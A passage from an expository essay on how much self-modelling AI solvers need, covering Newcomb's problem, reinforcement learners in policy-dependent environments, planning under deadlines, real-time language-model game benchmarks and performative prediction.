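A small change to the story removes the solver from the problem. In most versions, according to Bell and colleagues, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize in a way the predictor fails to foresee. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent these versions. In one example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the predictor is right 75% of the time, so one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. Because each action has fixed odds, a program with no self-model could compare the two averages and one-box.

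Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI. A program's individual choices can be unpredictable, but anyone with its source code may be able to work out or estimate the probabilities it uses. They also have everyday cases in mind, such as self-driving cars whose known caution encourages other drivers to cut in front of them.

### Learners that rate single actions

Many learning programs would do badly at Newcomb's problem. A *value-based* learner estimates the future reward for each action in each state, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimates as rewards arrive. It doesn't represent its own policy as something that could affect those rewards.

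Suppose such a learner one-boxes 90% of the time. It finds that one-boxing pays about 9 and two-boxing about 14, so it starts two-boxing more often. By the time it one-boxes only 10% of the time, those payoffs have fallen to 1 and 6. Two-boxing still pays 5 more, so the learner keeps shifting toward it. Its overall average payoff has dropped from 9.5 to 5.5, even though every comparison it made was accurate.

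Bell and colleagues prove a general result about where such learners can end up. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the solver follows that policy. Their theorem has two conditions:

- In the long run, the learner almost always takes an action whose estimated value is highest or nearly so.
- If its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

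If a learner meets both conditions and its policy converges, the policy it reaches is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing is not strongly ratifiable because two-boxing would pay more under that policy. The only strongly ratifiable policy is always two-boxing, which earns half as much as the best policy.

Exploration matters to this result because a learner that stops trying an action may never correct a bad estimate of its value. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can converge only to a *weakly ratifiable* policy, in which all the actions it takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given state qualifies, including always one-boxing. So a learner might settle on one-boxing, the best policy, because it never finds out how well two-boxing pays.

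Ratifiable policies can be good. In another old puzzle, Death in Damascus, Death has predicted a traveller's policy and gone to the city where he expects to find them. The traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and surviving gives a reward of 10. If they stay with probability q, their expected reward is 20q(1 − q), which peaks at 5 when q is one half. Choosing evenly at random is both the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one. Randomizing is essential here, whereas every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize.

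Some learners cannot reach this policy. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes its highest-rated action except on a small proportion of turns, when it chooses at random, so it never divides its choices evenly between the two cities and never settles on a policy. A *softmax* learner, which is more likely to take an action the higher its estimated value, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo still receives 5. The best policy in that variant is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles on any policy.

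They expect most real situations to be only partly policy-dependent, so they still see value-based learning as a promising starting point. But their results suggest that more practice alone will not teach a value-based learner to one-box, because the estimates it would need to change are already correct.

### Agents that rate whole policies

One remedy is to compare policies instead of actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents that cannot assign a probability to every possibility and so judge each option by its worst case. For each policy on a list of candidates, the agent computes the lowest expected reward consistent with what it knows, taking into account how the environment would respond to that policy.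 It then adopts the policy for which this value is highest and draws an action from it. In the experiments, the environment receives both the action and the policy, as an extended environment does.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or 0 in the opaque one. The predictor has accuracy α, from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is 10 times that probability, plus 1 whenever the agent also takes the transparent box:

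10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The factor 20α − 11 is positive when α is above 0.55, so one-boxing is best even with a predictor only slightly better than chance. Below 0.55, two-boxing is best. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on both sides of the threshold. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus.

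This is a narrow demonstration. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. Each problem also involves a single kind of decision and no changing state. Calculating the prediction separately for each policy helps the agent, while the worst-case reasoning seems to contribute little, since the agent is not uncertain about how the problem works. The experiment doesn't show that a program could discover that its environment is policy-dependent. Bell and colleagues mention work on learning to predict reward directly from a policy, which could in principle avoid the problems of value-based learners, but they leave open how practical it is.

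An agent that rates policies has a thin self-model: it represents the rules it might follow and uses their consequences to choose what to do. A program that someone has hard-wired to one-box does equally well without a self-model. As with Shannon's dictionary of chess moves, somebody else has already worked out the answer. Compiling the dictionary only requires comparing moves in each position, but writing the one-boxing program requires comparing whole policies, because the predictor responds to those.

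Cooper and colleagues study a different remedy, in which the solver keeps judging actions by their effects but becomes unsure where it is. To make a prediction, the predictor might run a simulation of the solver, and the solver cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is the original, one-boxing costs it $1,000. With equal probabilities for the two cases, the advantage of one-boxing is:

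0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This reasoning requires the solver to model its own physical existence, since it has to consider which running copy of the program it is. Cooper and colleagues show that the reasoning has limits. If the environment responds to the policy in sudden jumps, then for some problems no reasonable way of assigning these probabilities always permits the best policy.

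### The Tempting Button

Alexander and colleagues designed extended environments in which a learner without a self-model should struggle. One is called Tempting Button. On each turn, the solver has a 25% chance of seeing a button. If there is a button, pushing it earns +1 and not pushing it earns −1. If there is no button, the solver's action does not affect the reward. The environment simulates the solver to find out whether it would have pushed a button at that point, and gives −1 if it would have and +1 if it would not.

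always pushing: 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5 per turn

never pushing: −0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = +0.5 per turn

Whenever a button is present, pushing it brings an immediate reward and has no later consequences, but it is still better to be a solver that never pushes.

The researchers ran four standard learners for 100,000 steps each, using five random seeds. The average scores per turn were −0.45 for Q-learning, −0.47 for DQN (which uses a neural network to estimate values), −0.50 for A2C and −0.24 for PPO. All four scored far below the +0.5 that a program can get by ignoring buttons. A2C and PPO adjust a policy directly, so their poor scores suggest that having an explicit policy is not enough. The solver also has to connect the rewards in empty rooms with what it would do if a button were there.

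A learner could find the better policy by spending one long stretch never pushing and another always pushing, then comparing the average rewards. It would then be treating its own policy as a possible cause of its rewards. We can see that never pushing is best without knowing which learner is involved, because that policy earns +0.5 for any solver.

Other environments in the collection have no answer that suits every solver. In one, the solver sees statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and earns rewards for correctly judging whether they are true, which depends on its own policy. Another rewards the solver for acting as it would if its learning rate, the size of the corrections it makes after each reward, were half its actual value. The right action then depends on the solver's computation as well as its policy.

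In software, the environment receives the code for creating the solver, makes its own copy, and trains the copy on any chosen history. The copy's behaviour shows what the real solver would have done after that history only if identically trained copies act identically.

### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also describe a way to add self-examination to any solver. The *reality check* of a solver π is a new solver that, before acting, checks whether it would have taken every action in the history. If so, it does what π would do. If not, it in effect treats the history as unreal, and from then on repeats the action it would have chosen at the start.

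They prove that in every ordinary environment, a solver and its reality check have exactly the same history. The proof goes one turn at a time:

1. The first percept is the same for both because an ordinary environment does not take the solver as an input.
2. There are no earlier actions to check, so both choose the same first action.
3. The histories are now identical, so the environment returns the same second percept.
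4. The only action in the record is one the new solver really did take. The check succeeds, and the new solver again acts as π would.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat for every later turn. A chess program with a reality check would review its earlier moves before each turn and play the same game it would have played without the check. The theorem doesn't imply that every self-model is useless in chess, and it doesn't account for the time the check takes.

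In an extended environment, the solver still never freezes in reality, but the environment may simulate a copy of it on a history it could never have produced, and that copy does freeze. For example, the environment Ignore Rewards gives a reward of +1 if the solver acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. An ordinary Q-learner responds to rewards, so with the rewards set to zero it would at some point have acted differently. The altered history therefore eventually becomes impossible for the Q-learner's reality check, and the simulated copy just repeats its first action. From then on, the environment rewards that action and punishes all others, which a Q-learner can easily learn.

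A January 2022 version of the paper tests this on 25 extended environments. Alexander and colleagues ran each solver for 100,000 steps in each environment and in its opposite, which reverses the sign of every reward. Including the opposites ensures that a solver scores 0 if it ignores its environment.

| Solver | Original score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
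| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reality check helped all four standard learners, PPO the most. But the highest score went to Simple, a crude program that takes the first action that has never led to punishment after the current observation. Simple doesn't examine itself, and adding the reality check lowered its score. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the library's lack of sophistication. Whatever the cause, a high score on these 25 environments is not good evidence of a self-model.

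The result also depends on the choice of environments. The researchers note that an environment could penalize solvers whose simulated copies freeze, although they consider this contrived. The 2022 draft conjectures that a reality check helps most standard learners on average across all suitably weighted extended environments. The later journal version makes a narrower conjecture, that the benefit is likely in environments that depend on what the solver would do in situations it could not have reached. Neither conjecture affects the theorem, which holds for every solver in every ordinary environment.

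### When the solver appears in its own model

The choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, which left an agent dividing zero by zero, is called the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant show that the problem is stranger for an agent that reasons by logical proof, because such an agent can prove that the ten is worthless.

Their agent knows its own source code and the code of the small universe it lives in, which pays out whatever bill the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. This looks sensible, but consider the statement P:

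*If the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0.*

The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent does get 5.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the ten.
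4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much by reasoning about its own code.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P itself.
6. P therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

The logic contains no mistake, so thinking longer does not help. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first will take the ten in this simple universe. But in a universe with the same payoffs and more complicated code, the misleading proof can be the shorter one.

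Making the agent slightly uncertain about its choice may not solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it judges turning right by what happens to damaged robots. Everitt and colleagues require an agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability, even though the agents they study follow deterministic policies. This lets the agent consider each action but makes the model deliberately inaccurate about the agent.

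Occasional random exploration works better, provided the agent cannot predict when it will explore. It can then learn from experience that taking the ten yields 10. But an action can have different results as a rare exception than as a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny random chance of theft but would never hire a guard whose normal policy was to steal.

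In the five-and-ten problem, any two agents that take the same bill get the same amount, so by the formal test the problem does not contain its solver. A program that compares 5 with 10 and has no model of itself will choose correctly. The trouble arises because the agent in this problem treats its own choice as a fact to be proved. In Newcomb's problem, leaving the solver out of the model does not help, because the predictor still has a model of the solver.

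### Fixed rules do not settle the question

A problem can have fixed rules and still contain its solver. In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs and the way the predictor fills the box never change, but the solver's policy helps determine the reward.

Fixed rules are not necessary either. Suppose a game has two levers, and the left lever gives a reward of 1 on odd-numbered turns while the right lever gives a reward of 1 on even-numbered turns. The rules change after every turn, but they change in the same way for every player. An ordinary environment receives the entire history, including the number of turns so far, so this game is an ordinary environment. The Bellman equation applies once the state records whether the turn is odd or even. The solver needs to keep count, but it doesn't need any information about itself. The length limit in AlphaZero's training games was similar because it depended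 on the number of moves played.

The same holds if the schedule is secret or the changes are random. The solver then has more to learn, but what it has to learn is about the game. All four combinations are possible:

| | Outcome depends only on the history | Outcome also depends on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules stay the same** | Chess | Newcomb's problem |
| **Rules change on a schedule** | The two-lever game | Newcomb's problem with a prize that grows every day |

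The rules of Newcomb's problem are fixed in the sense that a single unchanging rule sets the odds for every solver. The odds differ between solvers because the rule takes the solver's policy as one of its inputs. As a value-based learner's policy shifts, its average reward for one-boxing falls from 9 to 1, just as it would if someone were changing the payoffs. If "fixed" instead means that the rule doesn't take the policy as an input, then fixed rules keep the policy out only by definition.

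Fixed rules make a problem easier in other ways. The state can be smaller because it doesn't have to include the date or the turn number, and what a solver learned yesterday still applies today. These advantages are the same whether or not the outcome depends on the solver's policy.

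## When the time spent computing changes the task

The two-lever game changes after every turn, however long a turn takes. Suppose the levers switch every second instead, so that the left one gives a reward of 1 during odd-numbered seconds and the right one does during even-numbered seconds. A program that takes one second to choose will select the left lever during an odd-numbered second but pull it a second later, when only the right one gives a reward. It never gets a reward, because it has the correct rules but no information about how long it takes to choose.

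This is computation feedback because the time a program spends computing determines the state of the game when it acts, even though the levers switch on the same schedule for every player. Most puzzles exclude this effect by assuming that nothing changes until the solver acts. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding the Time to Think* that standard reinforcement learning makes the same assumption.

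*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) presents the difference as two short loops. In the first, the program receives a state and computes for any length of time, and the environment moves to the next state only after the program has finished. In the second, the environment moves on at fixed intervals, applying the program's action if one is ready and a "null" action if not. With a long enough interval, the second loop behaves like the first.

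Under the formal test, whether such a task contains its solver depends on what counts as an output. If an output is only a move, two programs that choose the same moves can get different results because one is slower. If an output also includes the time at which the move arrives, any two programs that submit the same moves at the same times get the same results, so the environment is an ordinary one, not a policy-dependent one. The clock still makes the solver's choice harder, because the solver has to commit to a computation before it knows when that computation will end.

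### Planning before, and planning during

Research on automated planning has names for the different ways time can enter. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, distinguish three settings:

- In *offline planning*, the clock starts at zero when the plan is finished, so planning time costs nothing.
- In *situated planning*, the clock runs while the program plans, and the program must have a complete plan before it takes the first action.
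- In *concurrent planning and execution*, the clock also runs, but the program may start acting before the plan is complete. It only has to decide on each action by the time that action starts.

One of their examples is a self-driving car with a truck backing towards it. The car should probably move out of the way now and work out its route later. A robot cooking dinner to a deadline might likewise put a large pot of water on to boil before it has decided how to get all the ingredients.

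To choose well in the last two settings, a program needs some idea of how long its planning will take. A *performance profile* gives the probability M(t) that a search finishes within t units of computing time, for each t. The profile describes the solver, since a faster processor or a better search method changes it without changing anything in the outside world.

The deadline is a separate matter, and the program may be uncertain about that too. If m(t) is the probability that the search finishes after exactly t minutes, and the search starts at time b and runs without interruption, then:

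probability of a plan in time = Σ m(t) × P(the deadline has not passed at time b + t)

The first factor in each term concerns the solver and the second concerns the world, so a program that uses this formula to decide what to do is using a model of its own computation.

### The train and the taxi

*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to compute, that is small enough to work by hand. An agent must reach terminal C of an airport within 30 minutes, and it has two unfinished plans.

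The train leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. With probability 0.8 it stops next to terminal C; otherwise the agent also needs a 10-minute bus ride. The agent needs 8 more minutes of planning to find out where the train stops.

Calling the taxi takes 2 minutes and the ride takes 20. Paying takes 1 or 10 minutes, with equal probability. Finishing this plan takes 4 or 8 minutes of computing, also with equal probability.

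First suppose that the agent must finish a plan before it acts. The train plan cannot work because it takes 8 minutes to compute and the train leaves in 6. The taxi journey takes 23 minutes if payment is quick, so the agent must call a taxi by minute 7. If payment is slow, the journey takes 32 minutes and the agent arrives too late no matter when it calls.

Splitting planning time equally between the two plans fails with certainty. By minute 7, each has had 3.5 minutes, and the taxi plan needs at least 4. The best situated policy gives all the time to the taxi. It succeeds if planning takes 4 minutes and payment is quick:

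0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Now let the agent act while it plans. The best policy is to work on the taxi plan for 4 minutes and call the taxi if planning finishes and payment turns out to be quick. Otherwise, the agent boards the train and plans the rest during the ride, which leaves ample time for the 8 minutes of computing. The train works with probability 0.8, so the total is:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85

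| Policy | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Split planning time equally, then act | 0 |
| Plan only the taxi, then act | 0.25 |
| Board the train and plan on the way | 0.80 |
| Plan the taxi for 4 minutes, then take the train if necessary | 0.85 |

The third row, which follows from the same figures, weakens the case for a detailed self-model. An agent that simply boards the train does nearly as well as one that consults its performance profile, provided it can finish planning before the train arrives.

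In this example, neither route works with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so no solver can do better than 0.9. A processor twice as fast would reach that limit, because it would always finish the taxi plan within 4 minutes and know whether to call a taxi or board the train. The limit depends on the trains and taxis but, like the optimal value V*, not on the solver. This agent can achieve at most 0.85, and the difference comes entirely from its speed.

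To find that policy, Elboher and colleagues model the situation as a Markov decision process whose actions include "spend the next minute on search 1". Its state contains the time, the minutes spent on each search, which searches have failed, how many actions the agent has started, and how long the current action has left to run. Unlike in SAT or untimed chess, the problem state here includes part of the search record, because it helps determine which journeys are still possible.

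Solving this larger problem exactly is NP-hard, and the time spent solving it counts too. Practical programs therefore use quick rules, such as giving the next slice of time to the search that a delay would damage most.

### Tests with planning programs

Elboher and colleagues tested several such rules on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. They first solved 10,000 puzzles with a standard search algorithm and recorded how many positions the search examined and how long each solution was. They then grouped these records by a simple estimate of the distance to the goal, which gave them a performance profile for each value of the estimate. These profiles, which were histograms of the solver's past work, served as its self-model.

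Each test gave a program between 2 and 50 partial plans to divide its time among. The deadline was four times the estimated distance to the goal, and each slide took 1, 2 or 3 units of time. Each algorithm ran 100 times on each of the 10 test problems in every setting. When slides were quick, most methods had a high chance of success. As slides became slower, methods that had to finish planning before acting succeeded less often, while success fell much less for methods that could act early.

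An exact solution gave the best chance of success but became infeasible with more than two partial plans. Some very simple rules, under which the program planned as usual and acted only when a plan was about to expire, did slightly worse than the best approximate methods but ran orders of magnitude faster. In all these tests, the researchers drew the search times at random from the same performance profiles that the programs used, so every program had an accurate self-model. The experiment shows how a program can use such a profile, but it didn't test how well a program can estimate one.

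Coles and colleagues faced that second problem when they built early action into a working planner. Their program estimates its remaining search time from statistics it gathers as it runs, including how many other positions it typically examines between generating a position and returning to it. These estimates can be badly wrong early in a search. Such a mistake wastes a little computation if the planner is only searching, but a planner that also acts may do something it cannot undo. Coles and colleagues therefore let the planner take an action only after it had examined at least 10 positions beneath that action, and only if the gain in the estimated probability of success reached a set minimum. They tried minimums of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.025.

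They compared this planner with an otherwise identical one that had to finish planning before acting, on problems from a robotics competition with one, two or three robots. They measured time by the number of positions examined, so they could simulate processors of different speeds on the same tasks. The planner that could act early solved more problems on slow processors, but its advantage shrank as the processor got faster. When they lowered the requirement from 10 examined positions to 1, the planner that finished planning first did better at the higher speeds. A poor self-model can therefore be worse than always waiting, at least when there is enough time to wait.

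Robots can also learn their planning times from experience. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) consider a robot fetching a pot for a cook who needs it within 15 minutes. One pot is close but under a stack of dishes, and the other is far away but easy to pick up. The robot doesn't know how long either option will take to carry out, or how long it will take to compute the arm movements. The researchers learn a model of these times from records of earlier planning if there are any, and otherwise use reinforcement learning to choose directly which option to work on.

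### The chess clock

A chess clock limits each player's time without changing the rules about the pieces, and a player who runs out of time normally loses. The problem state must then include the time left on both clocks, but these times are facts about the game, like the move number. If another program took over as White, it would have the same position and the same time left on White's clock.

The new program would search at its own speed, not White's. Stockfish examines far more positions per second than AlphaZero, so the two programs can do different amounts of search in the same ten seconds. Each also has to divide its remaining time between the current move and later ones. Muppidi and colleagues note that chess and Go engines have traditionally done this with hand-written rules.

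Muppidi and colleagues replaced the handwritten rules with a small neural network, which they call a gate. Their tests included Speed Hex, a timed version of Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board, and Speed Go on a nine-by-nine board. In both games, the position doesn't change while a player thinks, but each continuation the search plays out takes one tick off the player's clock. Before every move, the gate chooses how many ticks to use: 2, 8, 32 or 128 in Hex, and 16, 32, 64 or 96 in Go.

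The main program, built like AlphaZero, was already trained, and its parameters stayed fixed. The gate received the position, the remaining time, and some of the main program's internal features, including its estimate of who was winning. Trained only on results, the gate learned when a longer search was worth the time. Across Speed Hex, Speed Go and three video games, it did better than programs that always used the same search budget and simple rules of thumb.

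Deciding how long to think also takes time, which could lead to an endless regress. The gate avoids this in practice because it needs only one quick pass through a network, which takes orders of magnitude less computation than a search. Its inputs also partly indicate how settled the position is, so it may use a little information about the program's knowledge as well as its computation.

In the video games, the characters keep moving during the search, so the program uses a second kind of self-model. In Pac-Man, the search can last up to four frames, and a fast "reflex" policy supplies a move for each frame in the meantime. The search starts by simulating those same reflex moves, so that it plans from the position Pac-Man will be in when the search ends. Predicting its own moves in this way requires a model of part of its own policy. A chess program doesn't need this because none of its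 own pieces move until it has finished searching.

### Language models in games that keep moving

Most tests of language models pause the task while the model computes. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) points out that pausing a game keeps the effect of delay out of the score. Without the pause, Mario may keep running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) makes delay part of the task in high-frequency trading and a fighting game, where the reward depends on both the decision and how long it took.

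*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison because it changes only the speed of the task. It uses 100 small visual games built by coding programs. In one, the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys drift around the screen. Each game can run at normal speed, run more slowly, or pause until the model acts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a very high reasoning setting, solved 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% at four times slower, 48% at sixteen times slower, 57% at sixty-four times slower, and 75% when the games paused.

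At a low reasoning setting, Astra solved 8% of the games at normal speed and 58% when the games paused while it reasoned. Longer reasoning added 1 percentage point at normal speed and 17 points with the pauses. A person who tried 20 of the games at normal speed solved 9 of them.

Astra's score at normal speed rose from 9% to 31% when it could write programs to play for it. For the drifting keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in a screenshot and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. The model could write the script slowly because the script then reacted quickly without further reasoning by the model. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. Its system, AgileThinker, combines extended planning with quick reactions, and it did better than either approach alone as tasks became harder and time shorter.

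Schneider and colleagues instead trained one model to decide when to stop reasoning. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and two simple games: Snake, and Frogger, in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic. They measured game time in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces, so the results did not depend on hardware. With shorter intervals between game updates, the model could write less before the cars moved again.

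The table gives the percentage of games each model won in a version of Frogger that none of them had trained on, where the frog must cross the road and return. The first model had trained on games that paused while it computed. The second had a fixed limit on its computation, so it always acted before the next update. The third had trained on games that kept running while it computed.

| Tokens between updates | Trained without a clock | Fixed limit | Chooses when to stop |
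|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 91.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 88.3 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 69.3 |

In this test, the first model made no wrong moves and lost only because cars hit the frog while it was still thinking. The second always moved in time and lost only because of bad moves. With 400 tokens available, the fixed limit worked slightly better than training the model to choose when to stop, so that training helped only under real time pressure.

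Part of the improvement came from a method simpler than a self-model, in which Schneider and colleagues fed each new state of the game into the model's text while it was still reasoning. A model that receives the cars' current positions doesn't have to predict how far they will move while it reasons. In Snake, with 200 tokens between updates, training with the game running raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.16 to 0.56, and adding these updates raised it to 0.94. At 50 tokens, the updates added only 0.05, perhaps because the model had so little time to use them. These results cover one small model in two games.

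### Asking a model how long it will take

A model could also estimate its running time directly. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested this with 68 tasks, including writing code, summarizing and solving logic problems. Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would take. The typical estimate was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, though both tended to give longer estimates for longer tasks. For two small open models, the estimates had no significant relation to the actual times.

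Garikaparthi then asked models which of two tasks would take them longer, using 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 was right about 2 of them, which suggests that it was judging difficulty instead of its own speed. Estimates made after the tasks were not much better. GPT-4o said it had spent 42 seconds on tasks that took 8. The sample of pairs is small, and stronger models have appeared since.

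The reason seems to be mainly that a language model's input doesn't include its own speed, which depends on the hardware, the number of other users and the network. The model learns from its training data how long people take over such tasks, and its instructions may include the current time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that models can connect the number of tokens in a conversation with the time it took, and that they shorten their answers when a user is in a hurry. A model may therefore be able to estimate roughly how much it has written but not convert that into seconds. The software around the model can do the conversion by measuring the model's speed and setting a timer.

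### How small the self-model can be

Fixing the time per move removes most of the need for a self-model. Many search methods are *anytime* algorithms, which always have a current best answer and usually improve it as they run. Such a chess program can search until a timer goes off and then play the best move it has found. It doesn't need to estimate its own speed, because it never has to predict when it will finish. Someone still has to choose the time limit, but a person can do that in advance.

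Schneider and colleagues trained a version of their model that gave only a move, with no reasoning. Time pressure had no effect on it, although it scored poorly overall. Shannon's dictionary of correct chess moves would play perfectly, and if looking up a move took no time, it would never lose on the clock. So in principle, perfect play against a clock does not require a self-model unless the program has to work out its answers.

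How much a fixed limit hurts performance depends on the task. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) trained robots to adjust their planning time in three environments. Adjusting it helped when some moments needed more thought than others, such as when a robot came near moving obstacles. But in a task of pushing objects across a surface, the robot learned to use the same planning time throughout and performed as well as with the best fixed limit. In Frogger at 50 tokens, by contrast, the model with a fixed limit won 24% of games and the flexible model won 69%.

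The lever game shows why a constant delay is easy to handle. A simple learner with a one-second delay would discover by trial and error that the right lever gives a reward whenever the learner has just seen an odd-numbered second. It would treat this as a fact about the levers and never represent its own delay. This stops working if the delay changes from one choice to the next. If the learner can also choose how long to think, it has to compare computations of different lengths, which requires some information about how long each would take and how much it would help.

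That information is about the solver's computation, and it can be very small. For the levers, it is a single number. For the 15-puzzle, it was a set of histograms, and for Speed Go, it was whatever the gate had learned about when to search for longer. A program may also predict its running time when it has no deadline, for example to choose between two methods, but a bad prediction then only wastes computation, whereas under a deadline it can lose the game. In both cases, the program can do without a representation of its hardware or of how it would behave in situations that never arise. It needs to predict its own moves only if it keeps acting while it computes.

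## When an answer changes the fact it is about

Predicting a protein's shape with AlphaFold doesn't change the shape, but a forecast about people can change what they do and so make itself wrong. Suppose an accident partly blocks the main road near a concert hall, and a navigation app works out that a country road would be faster. If the app sends the whole audience that way, the country road fills up and the forecast is wrong. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use a case like this to introduce their survey of the subject, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Even an app that found the route instantly would make the same mistake, because the error comes from drivers following its answer.

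Output feedback can also make a forecast more likely to come true. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it judges that they are likely to default, the higher payments make a default more likely.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction p. The prediction comes true if R(p) = p. If predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and R has no sudden jumps, at least one such p must exist. On a graph, the curve of R starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so it must meet the diagonal, where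 R(p) = p, at some point. The argument does not show how to find such a p.

### Ten plus half the prediction

Suppose some quantity always comes out at 10 plus half the published prediction:

R(p) = 10 + p/2

When an outcome equals 10 plus half the forecast, a forecaster who ignores the forecast's effect predicts 10, the outcome without a forecast, and the result is 15. If the forecaster then predicts the latest result each time, a forecast of 15 leads to 17.5, and a forecast of 17.5 leads to 18.75. The forecasts approach 20, which is correct because 10 + 20/2 = 20.

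A forecaster given the formula could solve p = 10 + p/2 and predict 20 immediately. The refitting forecaster converges on 20 without the formula, and without any representation of itself or its forecasts' effects. In its data, the quantity rises by less each time.

This works only if the outcome does not respond too strongly:

| Outcome | Successive predictions | Prediction that would come true |
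|---|---|---|
| 10 plus half the prediction | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | 20 |
| 10 minus half the prediction | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, … | about 6.67 |
| 10 minus the prediction | 10, 0, 10, 0, … | 5 |
| 10 plus twice the prediction | 10, 30, 70, 150, … | −10 |

The first two sequences converge, the third alternates forever, and the fourth diverges. If the forecaster moved only halfway towards each new outcome, the third sequence would go from 10 to 5 and stay there. The fourth would still diverge, because even a half step leads further from the correct value.

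Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general condition. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For a program with parameters θ, they write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that program. Retraining means repeatedly choosing the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the previous parameters produced. It is sure to converge to a single stable point if

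ε < γ / β

- ε is the *sensitivity*, a limit on how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around the best parameters.
- β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change.

For the squared error of a single number, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the first row of the table, ε is one half. The theorem also guarantees that each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. This matches the example, where the distance from 20 goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

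### Stable and optimal predictions

In the first example, the prediction that retraining finds is also the best one, because predicting 20 leaves no error. The two can come apart when the outcome involves chance. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define two goals:

- A program is *performatively stable* if no other program has a lower average error on the data that this program produces.
- A program is *performatively optimal* if its average error on its own data is at least as low as any other program's average error on *its* own data.

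One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, if the forecast gives heads a probability of p, the true chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p. The table gives the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

| Forecast for heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
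| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

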